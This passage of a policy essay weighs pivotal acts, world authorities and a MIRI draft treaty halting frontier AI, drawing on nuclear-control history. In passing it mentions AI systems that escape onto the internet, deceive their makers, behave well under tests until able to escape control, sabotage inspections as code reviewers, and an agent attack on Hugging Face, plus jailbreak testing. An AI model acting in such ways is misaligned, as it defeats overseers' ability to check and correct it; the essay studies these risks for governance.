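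The second step is also open to dispute. If Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption held, people with aligned AI could protect themselves from the unsafe projects without shutting those projects down.

The premise about consent depends heavily on how dangerous waiting is. Someone who thinks waiting carries a 95 per cent risk of extinction may accept a 40 per cent risk of disaster from acting, while someone who puts the risk of waiting at 10 per cent will consider acting more dangerous. The result will affect them both. If several groups can act, the first to do so will tend to be unusually pessimistic about waiting or unusually confident in its own system, and either judgment could be mistaken.

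### Critch's objections

Critch is mainly concerned about the effects of intending to take such control in the years before anyone can do it. A laboratory that plans to shut down all the others has to hire people who will tolerate an extremely hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it. As it grows, its staff will distrust one another, since any new colleague might turn against the plan. If it obtains a powerful technology, it will be under pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

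Competitors will also learn of the plan, because staff change jobs and it will leak. Other companies will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, which gives them a stronger reason to win the race. A team that expects a rival to shut it down will also mind losing to that rival more, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this kind of hostility raises the risk of disaster. The plan is meant to end the race, but it could make the race more dangerous while it lasts.

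He also objects to the assumption that technologists must do everything themselves, including making all the judgements. He expects a leading company to develop other surprising capabilities well before AGI. The company could show them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible and who could then help bring in regulation. An AGI that intervened by force across the world might also be deceptive or misaligned in ways its makers did not understand.

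Critch thinks that humanity should have a way to disable hardware by force in an emergency, for instance if an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building AGI unsafely. He objects to AI developers planning it. He therefore accepts much of what the pivotal act is supposed to achieve but disagrees about who may do it.

The objections about trust and fear are predictions based on his knowledge of how laboratories work. He reported with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act view, so no laboratory's experience could confirm his predictions.

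### What defenders reply

Several readers replied that Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. One wrote that anyone who thought the United Nations could be persuaded would not favour acting alone. People who do favour it think that institutions will not listen, and telling them that the job belongs to humanity does not give them a practical alternative. This is a fair reply to the charge of bad logic, but it does not address the damage to trust or the risk of a worse race.

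The statement that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 makes the pessimists' forecast look somewhat weaker than it did in 2022. But the statement only asks to explore an institution, without the United States or China, and that is still far from stopping anyone.

Another reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler whom the whole world obeyed wouldn't need a superintelligence. Neither case is plausible, so a realistic plan needs some of both abilities.

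Critch later suggested that many states and companies, rather than one laboratory, could each carry out part of the same change under their own laws. The process would include secure computers and emergency shutdown equipment in many jurisdictions. Yudkowsky asked who would run the equipment, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen a shocking example because vague plans sound less frightening than they are. Spreading the work among many institutions makes it harder for one of them to seize control, but it does not by itself persuade an unwilling country to consent.

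A comment on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* also objects to the whole way of thinking. It argues that the concept nudges people towards heroic actions, although people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. Defenders answer that smaller steps will not be enough if a single uncontrolled AGI can kill everyone. They add that if there is even a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, it would be foolish to make the subject taboo. That is a good reason to discuss the idea, but a much weaker reason for a laboratory to adopt it as a plan.

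### A unilateral act and a treaty with the same effect

Suppose nobody on Earth can train an AI above some level of capability. One developer could have imposed this limit, or states could have agreed to it. The two cases differ in who decides and in what enforces the decision, so the difference is not purely one of legitimacy.

| | A powerful AI enforces it | People and ordinary technology enforce it |
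|---|---|---|
| One developer or state decides | a pivotal act | one state cuts off its rivals' supply of chips |
| Many states agree | a treaty policed by an aligned AI | a treaty with human inspectors |

The technical requirements depend mostly on which column an arrangement is in. Both arrangements on the left need a very capable AI that its operators can trust, and political approval, however broad, would not make an unreliable one safe. Those on the right need ways to count chips, inspect data centres and detect cheating. These are hard problems, but solving them does not require aligning a superintelligence.

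The legitimacy of a plan depends mostly on whether control is imposed unilaterally or by agreement. A state that cuts off its rivals' chips has not obtained their consent, however simple its methods. A treaty policed by AI could have the consent of everyone it bound, although they might regret it if they could not withdraw. If the parties use force against a country that never signed, that country has not consented either. It is in much the same position as the victim of a pivotal act, except that more governments have approved the decision, which makes abuse less likely.

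In practice, how capable the aligned AI must be depends on a forecast of how much governments will cooperate. A laboratory has no army or inspectors, so it needs an extremely capable AI to overcome everyone who would resist. If more governments cooperate, there is less resistance and a weaker AI is enough, and with enough cooperation, no such AI is needed.

A pivotal act and a treaty also differ in the order of events. For a pivotal act, the developer has to solve alignment and then control everyone else's AI before its lead runs out. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher estimates that a plan in which American companies race ahead of China might leave only a couple of months for safety problems. Under a treaty, development stops first, so alignment research can take longer.

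Whoever carried out either act would have to keep watching and intervening afterwards. If they destroyed every GPU, people would still know how to make more, and Yudkowsky describes the danger as another developer destroying the world "in six months or three years". Since the people they controlled would not have agreed to this, they would become a standing world authority over AI. They would not yet be a singleton in Bostrom's full sense, which includes power over matters such as taxation and territory, but a group with the world's only powerful AI could probably take those powers if it wanted them.

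Alignment and governance are therefore not separable in this plan's method. An engineer who designs a system to stop everyone else's AI has made a political choice before writing any code. Much of the underlying research is less tied to that choice. A method for making a system accept shutdown would be just as useful to a hospital, or to inspectors working under a treaty. People can also accept Critch's first two steps without accepting the third, as Critch himself does.

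### Whether anyone still defends the plan

By 2025, the argument's best-known supporters were publicly asking for a treaty, a change that was part of MIRI's wider move into policy. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would consider his new book a success if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down, according to The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*. He called anything less "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". In May 2026, MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and pointed to widespread calls for an international ban on superintelligence. A month later, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) highlighted astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's support for such a treaty.

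All of this is consistent with the 2022 argument. Yudkowsky already believed then that nobody was on course to align a system capable of a pivotal act, and one can believe that and still think the act would work if anyone could do it. The treaty keeps the first two steps and gives governments the job of stopping other projects.

Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) argues that MIRI's plan of around 2013, to build a "world-altering Friendly AI", was a bad one. People who knew the institute disagree about how central that plan was. Its defenders could say that nobody knew at the time how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment proved easy. Dai answers that a small team could run into safety problems that it would not recognise.

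A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* doubts that another builder would have done better. The commenter argues that any such project would probably put a few people in a position to seize world-altering power and expose the whole world to a risk that most of it does not want. If the project waited for global agreement, someone else would build the system in the meantime. A project can avoid this choice only if something else is already holding the other builders back.

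## Whether a dangerous technology requires a world authority

A careful developer can avoid racing only if something restrains the careless ones, and some people conclude that it would take a world authority to do this. People made the same argument before AI about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change, saying the danger was so great that every state must submit to a common power. If the argument is valid, accepting the technical finding of danger commits a person to supporting a world authority, and the technical and political questions can't be separated.

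### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) states the inference in its most general form. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do moderate harm or bring mixed results, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to careful policy.

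Nuclear physics is his example of luck, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A ban on physics research would fail because students would work out the secret, and nobody could collect all the world's glass in time. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion would have about 8,000 such people.

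The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

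- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance: states have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states pursue money, power and status, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

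A civilisation could in principle leave this condition by changing any of the three, but Bostrom expects little from changing motives. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the danger from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, since a handful of such people could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Different dangers need different remedies

He sorts vulnerabilities into four types, and they do not all call for the same political response.

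| Type | Example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "easy nukes" | so many people can cause mass destruction that some of them will | close policing in every country |
| 2a | "safe first strike" | a few powerful states gain by attacking first | an enforceable agreement among those states |
| 2b | "worse global warming" | a great many people each do slight damage | rules that nearly every state adopts |
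| 0 | "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that destroys the planet | everyone judges a technology safe and is mistaken | more caution and research beforehand |

In a note, Bostrom classifies the kind of race to superintelligence that Armstrong and colleagues modelled as type 2a. This classification fits a world in which only a few companies and states can afford to train the most capable systems. If people could train a dangerous system on a home computer, AI would be type 1, and preventing disaster could require surveillance of almost everybody.

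AI could also belong under type 0. If every laboratory and government wrongly believed that a new system was safe, a world authority would approve its launch as readily as a competing company would. Only better technical work could reveal the mistake. So even someone certain that AI is a black ball would not know which political order it requires, because that depends on how much dangerous systems cost to build and how well people can recognise them.

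### What Bostrom claims and what he leaves open

If the hypothesis is correct, it follows almost by definition that civilisation will probably suffer devastation unless it leaves the default condition. The argument also depends on three further claims: that some discoverable technology would devastate civilisation by default (a "black ball"), that only policing and global governance could give general protection, and that this protection would be worth its dangers.

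Bostrom argues for the claim about general protection. He calls the existence of a black ball an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. He offers a "pro tanto" reason for wanting the protection, which other reasons may outweigh, but gives no overall verdict on whether it would be worth having. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

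Bostrom describes how far the policing might have to go. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. If the tag cost about 140 dollars a person each year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers of the other ways a government could use the tags, and he suggests beginning with partial measures such as background checks in certain biology laboratories. Critics, including the investor Peter Thiel, have nonetheless treated the paper as a plea for world government.

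The critics still have a point. The paper says a great deal about the need for control and, as its author admits, almost nothing about its drawbacks. He also writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a rescue plan on everyone else, even by means that are not fully legitimate.

Bostrom's case for acting early is harder to dismiss. Treaties can take decades and a surveillance system would take years, while a discovery in biology might leave only days to respond, so governments that wait until a particular black ball comes into view could act too late. But building systems of control before they are needed also gives a future dictator time to take them over, a risk Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making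 the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### Technologies that require a political order

The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), distinguishes two ways a technology can be tied to a political arrangement. Some technologies require a particular arrangement, meaning people cannot run them without it. Others are only compatible with one, meaning they suit it well but would also work under another. Solar panels, for instance, suit a society of independent households, but a dictatorship can install them too.

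Winner also distinguishes how a technical system is run from how the society around it is governed. Even if a ship at sea needs a captain whom the crew obey, the country it belongs to does not need a king. He thought the atomic bomb did require authoritarian control, because people can keep such a weapon only under a strict, predictable chain of command. But this requirement applies inside the armed forces, and several democracies have had such chains of command for decades and remained democracies. Even this strong case therefore does not settle who should govern a country, let alone the world.

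The argument from danger is about what it takes to survive a technology, rather than what it takes to make the technology work. Nuclear weapons work in a world of rival states, but the world may not survive them under that arrangement. To show that survival requires a world authority, someone would have to show that every weaker arrangement would fail, which is mostly a claim about how governments behave.

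### From uranium to international ownership

In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was a member. They visited the bomb project's sites and spent more than seven weeks on the question. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, reached a conclusion that had surprised them too. People usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee above the consultants. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

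1. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits of it occur only in special geological conditions.
2. The route from uranium ore to a bomb is for much of its length the same as the route to a power station.
3. If states may follow that route for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to judge what each state intends, and they will probably fail.
4. If only an international body may mine uranium, enrich it or make plutonium, inspectors need not judge intentions, because any other mine or plant is illegal whatever its purpose.
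5. So an international body should own and run those activities.

Barnard and colleagues gave several reasons not to rely on inspectors. A single plant that separates the uranium used in bombs would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and perhaps students, which Americans would resent as much as anyone. Few talented people would want the job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon know less than the engineers they were checking. Barnard and colleagues therefore wanted the new body, the Atomic Development Authority, to develop atomic energy as well as police it.

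States and companies would keep the activities the consultants considered safe. These included radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors, and power stations running on "denatured" fuel, which contains an ingredient that makes the fuel unsuitable for bombs until that ingredient is removed.

The claims about uranium and about the route that bombs and power stations share came from physics. The claim that inspection would fail was about people and governments, and Barnard and colleagues described their reasons for it as "not merely technical". They also started from a political commitment to international control, which the United States, Britain and Canada had made in November 1945. Physics showed where control could work, because it could start with a scarce material, but someone who preferred to let America keep its lead could have accepted every fact about uranium and rejected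 the plan.

The Authority would also have been weaker than one might expect from its monopoly. States would have created it by ratifying a charter, and it could not have defended its plants, because any guards would have been little more than a token force. The consultants planned to spread the plants among countries so that if one state seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and could respond. Safety would have come from early warning and a balance of power, which both depend on states that can act independently, and a singleton leaves no such states.

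Some of the technical judgements soon came into question. Twelve days after publication, the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced that leading scientists from the bomb project had met to re-examine how much safety denaturing offered. Barnard and colleagues also thought that people might never reproduce on Earth the conditions in which light nuclei fuse in the sun. In 1954 the United States tested a fusion bomb that exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, more than double what its designers had calculated. The plan's central premise survived because a fusion bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, and therefore needs uranium or plutonium. But that was partly luck, and an authority that relied on a mistaken judgement about its chokepoint would have controlled the wrong materials.

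### What Baruch changed and why the plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told its new Atomic Energy Commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, and he wanted to bar the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, and so depended on the United States and the Soviet Union working together. Baruch's changes brought the plan closer to a world authority, because other states could have punished a great power over its objections. The United States could usually count on a majority in the Security Council then, so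 without its veto the Soviet Union would have lost its main protection there.

The two governments also disagreed about what should happen first. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviets wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before the controls began. Either order required one side to take a serious risk on the other's promise. The Soviet government also disliked intrusive inspections and was already building a bomb. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts how the talks dragged on until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

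Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other technologies. They found that when a technology threatens human survival, radical schemes of international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government may, for example, back a scheme because it expects its rival to refuse and take the blame. They also found that secrecy is likely to play an important part. Some of the facts behind the 1946 report's conclusions could not be published, so outsiders, including the Soviet government, were asked to take part of the reasoning on trust.

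The episode therefore counts against the simple prediction that extreme danger will lead states to create a common authority. Most of the governments involved agreed that the danger was extreme, but they could not agree on who should bear the risks of the transition to one. Their disagreement does not show that the plan was bad, since people often fail to do what would be best for them.

### What the world did instead

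Rival states relied on deterrence. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could be reasonably sure of striking back after an attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find, and this gave each less reason to strike first.

Governments adopted partial controls on nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material but does not own the world's uranium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* tentatively concludes that targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful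 monopoly over a dangerous technology.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but scholars disagree about how much of this was luck. President John F. Kennedy thought that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in nuclear war. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believed that the probability of nuclear war had always been very low. The historical record cannot settle the matter, because even if the true risk had been 1 per cent a year, the world would have had a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war.

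In Winner's terms, nuclear weapons have so far been compatible with a world of rival states, since humanity has survived this long without a world authority. Such an authority might still have been safer, and the present arrangement could fail next year. States have done better with some other dangers. Bostrom himself notes that they successfully dealt with ozone loss through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, although the incentives to cheat were much weaker than with a weapon.

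### How far AI resembles uranium

AI resembles nuclear technology in several respects. A country can develop powerful AI for peaceful reasons and later use it for war, so inspectors would have the same difficulty judging its intentions. No country is likely to keep a monopoly. The most capable systems also depend on advanced chips that few companies can make, so regulators might be able to control AI through the supply of chips, much as uranium offered a way to control nuclear weapons.

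But a trained AI model, unlike uranium ore, is a file that a thief can copy, and better methods can reduce the computing that a given capability needs. Based on well-tested physics, the consultants in 1946 thought that uranium would remain a chokepoint for at least a decade or two, but nobody can offer the same assurance about chips.

More importantly, physicists could estimate how much plutonium a bomb needed, so they could tell which reactors were too small to be dangerous. AI researchers have no comparable figure. They can measure how much computing went into a system, but they can't reliably tell whether it will pursue its intended aims once it is in use. An authority modeled on the 1946 proposal would therefore have to run dangerous projects itself without a dependable way to tell when they were safe. It would need solutions to alignment more than the Atomic Development Authority would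 have needed new physics.

Public opinion may also differ. By 1946 most people knew what had happened to Hiroshima. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection from an organisation that teaches AI safety courses, warns that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control them. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents alarmed specialists but caused nothing like the destruction of Hiroshima.

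Agreement might be easier to reach on AI than on the bomb, because an AI system that escaped control would threaten its owners too, while a bomb threatens the people it is aimed at. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat than Stalin did. However, a government that trusted its own engineers to keep control would see AI much as Stalin saw the bomb, as something it could not leave to its rivals. Good evidence about whether control is possible might therefore help an agreement more than stronger penalties would.

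### A tyranny with nothing outside it

The main argument against a world authority is that it could become a tyranny that nobody could end. The economist Bryan Caplan made this case in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He observed that past totalitarian governments changed or fell mainly because less committed successors replaced leaders who died, as happened after Stalin and Mao, and because rulers and subjects could see that freer countries were richer. A world state would have no freer neighbours, and new technology might help a ruler choose loyal successors or even postpone death.

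Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it fell to one. Nobody has a method for checking these guesses, but the gap between the last two shows how much protection he thought separate states provide.

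Events in 1989 illustrate his point. In September, Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left. The Berlin Wall opened within two months. East Germans could escape their government without first overthrowing it because a second government let them through and a third took them in. Under a world state, they would have had nowhere to go and no foreign broadcasts from which to learn that others lived differently.

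Bostrom, who had made a similar point about singletons, accepts much of this but adds that refusing to build such institutions might not lower the risk of tyranny. After losing several cities, people would probably accept almost any surveillance, so a careful system built beforehand might prevent a much harsher one. This is possible, but everyone who builds such a system will believe it is careful.

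An authority over AI alone would be much narrower than the single world country that Caplan had in mind, but its powers might grow. If most of the economy and the armed forces came to depend on AI, a body that could switch off any data centre could threaten any government. Its founders could reduce this risk by letting states withdraw, or by leaving them enough strength to resist, but this would also make the authority less able to stop those states from building dangerous AI.

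### Comparing two risks

A person deciding whether to support a world authority has to compare two changes in probability. Let *r* be the amount by which the authority would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and *t* the amount by which it would increase the chance of lasting tyranny. Let *v* be how many times as bad as the catastrophe the tyranny would be, so that *v* = 1 if they are equally bad. Ignoring its other effects, the authority is worth having only if *r* is greater than *v* × *t*.

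Suppose two people think an AI catastrophe and tyranny equally bad, and both accept Caplan's figures for a single world state, so that *t*, the added risk of tyranny, is 24.9 percentage points. One believes that such a state would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 50 to 10 per cent. That is a reduction of 40 points, so she should support it. The other believes that it would cut the risk from 10 to 2 per cent, which is only 8 points, so he should oppose it. They could disagree in this way even if they agreed about the result of every experiment on AI systems. Both should support a narrower agency that reduced the danger from AI just as much but raised the risk of tyranny by only 2 points.

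Technical research can change these estimates but can't determine them on its own. If researchers showed that present training methods fail in very capable systems, the chance of catastrophe without any controls would look higher. But *r* also depends on whether developers would stop voluntarily and whether an authority would catch those who cheated. *t* depends on constitutions, courts and the people who run them, and *v* is a moral judgement. Someone who would choose life under a tyranny over extinction would set *v* below 1, but others might reasonably think that a tyranny without end would be worse.

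The danger still matters politically. Someone who is nearly certain that everyone will die without a world authority, and who thinks extinction would be worse than having one, cannot easily refuse to support it. But that support follows from all of these beliefs together, and most of them are about politics.

The size of *r* also depends on the alternative to the authority. If the alternative is no controls, an authority that cuts the risk from 50 to 10 per cent lowers it by 40 percentage points. If a treaty among the few states able to build the most dangerous systems would already cut it to 15 per cent, the authority lowers it by only 5 more. Barnard and colleagues urged anyone who doubted their plan to ask what the alternatives were, and wrote that they could find no tolerable one. Governments have since lived for eighty years with an alternative that Barnard's group rejected, and nobody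 has been able to measure the risk.

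## A treaty that halts development until alignment is solved

If an authority could keep everyone from building dangerous AI, the world might manage without solving alignment. A draft treaty from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, is detailed enough to test that idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for governments to sign, with a commentary on each. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general AI until people knew how to build a superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

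The halt would have to be worldwide because others would soon overtake anyone who stopped alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### The main rules

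The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries and would have to decide unanimously. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect training runs and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by any council member.

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses in total.

| Training run | Rule |
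|---|---|
| up to 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | the developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| above 10^24 FLOP | banned, apart from special exemptions |
| further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | banned, apart from special exemptions |

Developers could continue to run models they had already trained. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so people would go on using systems much larger than any a company could still legally train.

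The draft would also require any cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s to move to a declared site, where inspectors could check what it was being used for. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one that a well-funded university laboratory might own. The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or let people train large models across many small sites. It does not restrict research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

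Members could act against any country that tried to build a superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. They would normally start with sanctions and visa bans, but as a last resort they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first, and the others could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

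For most countries, this would amount to a world authority over AI, since refusing to sign would not exempt them. The two founders, however, could each veto a short-notice inspection of a suspected site of their own, because the council has to approve such inspections unanimously. Baruch had wanted to deny the great powers this protection in 1946. The founders would have to watch each other through their own intelligence services and their inspectors at declared sites. The draft lets a member use force before the council has reviewed the case, and asks the other members not to treat this as aggression. China seems unlikely to react so calmly to an American strike on one of its data centres, or the United States to a Chinese one, so the treaty would depend on deterrence between the founders.

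### From counting chips to restricting research

The research limits are the most unusual part of the draft, and they follow from how much computation sixteen H100 chips can do. One H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for training. Sixteen running at half their top speed perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second, or 2.5 × 10^23 a year, so they would need four years to reach the ban at 10^24. Scher and colleagues say two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. Few people would attempt a training run of either length.

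But each year, researchers have historically found ways to train models to a given level of capability with about a third of the computing needed the year before. If that continued during the halt, the protection would disappear quickly.

| Years into the halt | FLOP for a result that first took 10^24 | Time on 16 H100s | Unmonitored chips that would keep the original protection |
|---|---|---|---|
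| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days | 0.2 |

After four years, regulators would have to monitor anything more powerful than a fifth of an H100. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so this would include some home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research so that governments never need to monitor them.

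The rate of improvement is an average, and a single invention can exceed it. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Another invention like it would use up nearly two years of the margin at once. But the table assumes that danger begins with systems that now take 10^24 FLOP. If it begins at 10^27, the same protection would last about six years longer. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins.

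### How governments could check

Very large data centres are easy to find because they use as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in just over three weeks. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of the lower figure, those chips would be enough for such a site.

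Research is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half the innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Anyone could own a cluster twice that size without inspection, so counting chips cannot enforce the ban on research. The paper lists 28 other methods that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and automatic review of code.

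Some facts make the inspectors' job easier. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable AI. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so anyone cheating would eventually want to test their ideas on a big cluster, where inspectors might notice an unfamiliar training method. Most people also obey the law. Scher guesses, very tentatively, that a criminal ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in the same proportion, the four years in the table would become at least forty.

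However, progress may not depend so closely on the number of people working on it, and AI systems may soon do much of the work. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing systems could contribute much to building a superintelligence. By June 2026 Scher thought AI might be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when a treaty came into force. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts, so inspectors would have fewer people to question and there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

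The automatic code reviewers would be AI systems, and Scher notes that inspectors would have to make sure the reviewers were not sabotaging the inspection. So even a treaty meant to give people time to solve alignment might need AI reliable enough to help enforce it. That is still an alignment problem, though a far smaller one than aligning a superintelligence, and human inspectors could check samples of the reviewers' work.

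The treaty could also become less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves its rival less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can last until about month 19. It can last until month 25 or 26 if both countries carry out matching safety research that each can verify, and until about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These numbers depend on the example's assumptions and are not forecasts. To slow the growth in computing power, the MIRI draft would let the council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. Gan's result also suggests that safety research could help a halt last, as well as benefit from it.

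### Who would declare alignment solved

Scher and colleagues think alignment needs the treaty because they believe AI developers are not on track to solve it before somebody builds a superintelligence. They point out that developers still cannot prevent easier failures, such as chatbots that lie to users or answer cleverly phrased harmful requests.

The treaty also needs alignment if it is ever to end well. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt:

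- a strong alignment field that has successfully solved problems for years
- established agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious development project under global monitoring

But the draft does not make anyone responsible for deciding whether the world has met these conditions. The treaty would have no end date, and amending it would take a unanimous council. In practice, the United States and China would both have to agree to end the halt, so either could prolong it alone. One of them might do so because it was behind in AI and did not want the race to restart.

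The evidence would also be indirect, because nobody would have a superintelligence to test during the halt. Researchers could test their methods only on weaker systems, and a method that worked on all of these might still fail on a system clever enough to recognise the tests. Every plan for building a superintelligence involves this uncertainty, but the treaty would make a group of officials take responsibility for it.

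Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how such a decision might work. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveys sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke finds that the conditions easiest to verify tend to be the least informative about safety. Anyone can see that five years have passed, for example, but this does not show that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is more relevant, but experts may disagree about how much is enough.

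Governments could appoint a council of experts, but they would still have to decide what to ask it. If they asked for the probability of a catastrophe, they might reject the answer because they cared about other risks, such as unemployment, or wanted to be more or less cautious. If they asked for the solution to a specific problem, companies would work to meet the wording of the condition, even if that didn't serve its purpose. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded in all ten cases. When the testers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a certifier who had relied on the first result would have been wrong.

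Finke suggests raising the limit on computing in stages. This seems better than a single decision, because each stage would give some evidence about the next. This approach would not catch a system that behaved well until it was capable enough to escape control, but it would reduce the harm from many other mistakes.

He also recommends a much shorter agreement than MIRI's. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Disagreement would therefore tend to end the halt, whereas under MIRI's plan it would prolong it. The choice between the two plans depends mostly on whether a person thinks restarting too early is worse than never restarting.

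### If the solution never comes

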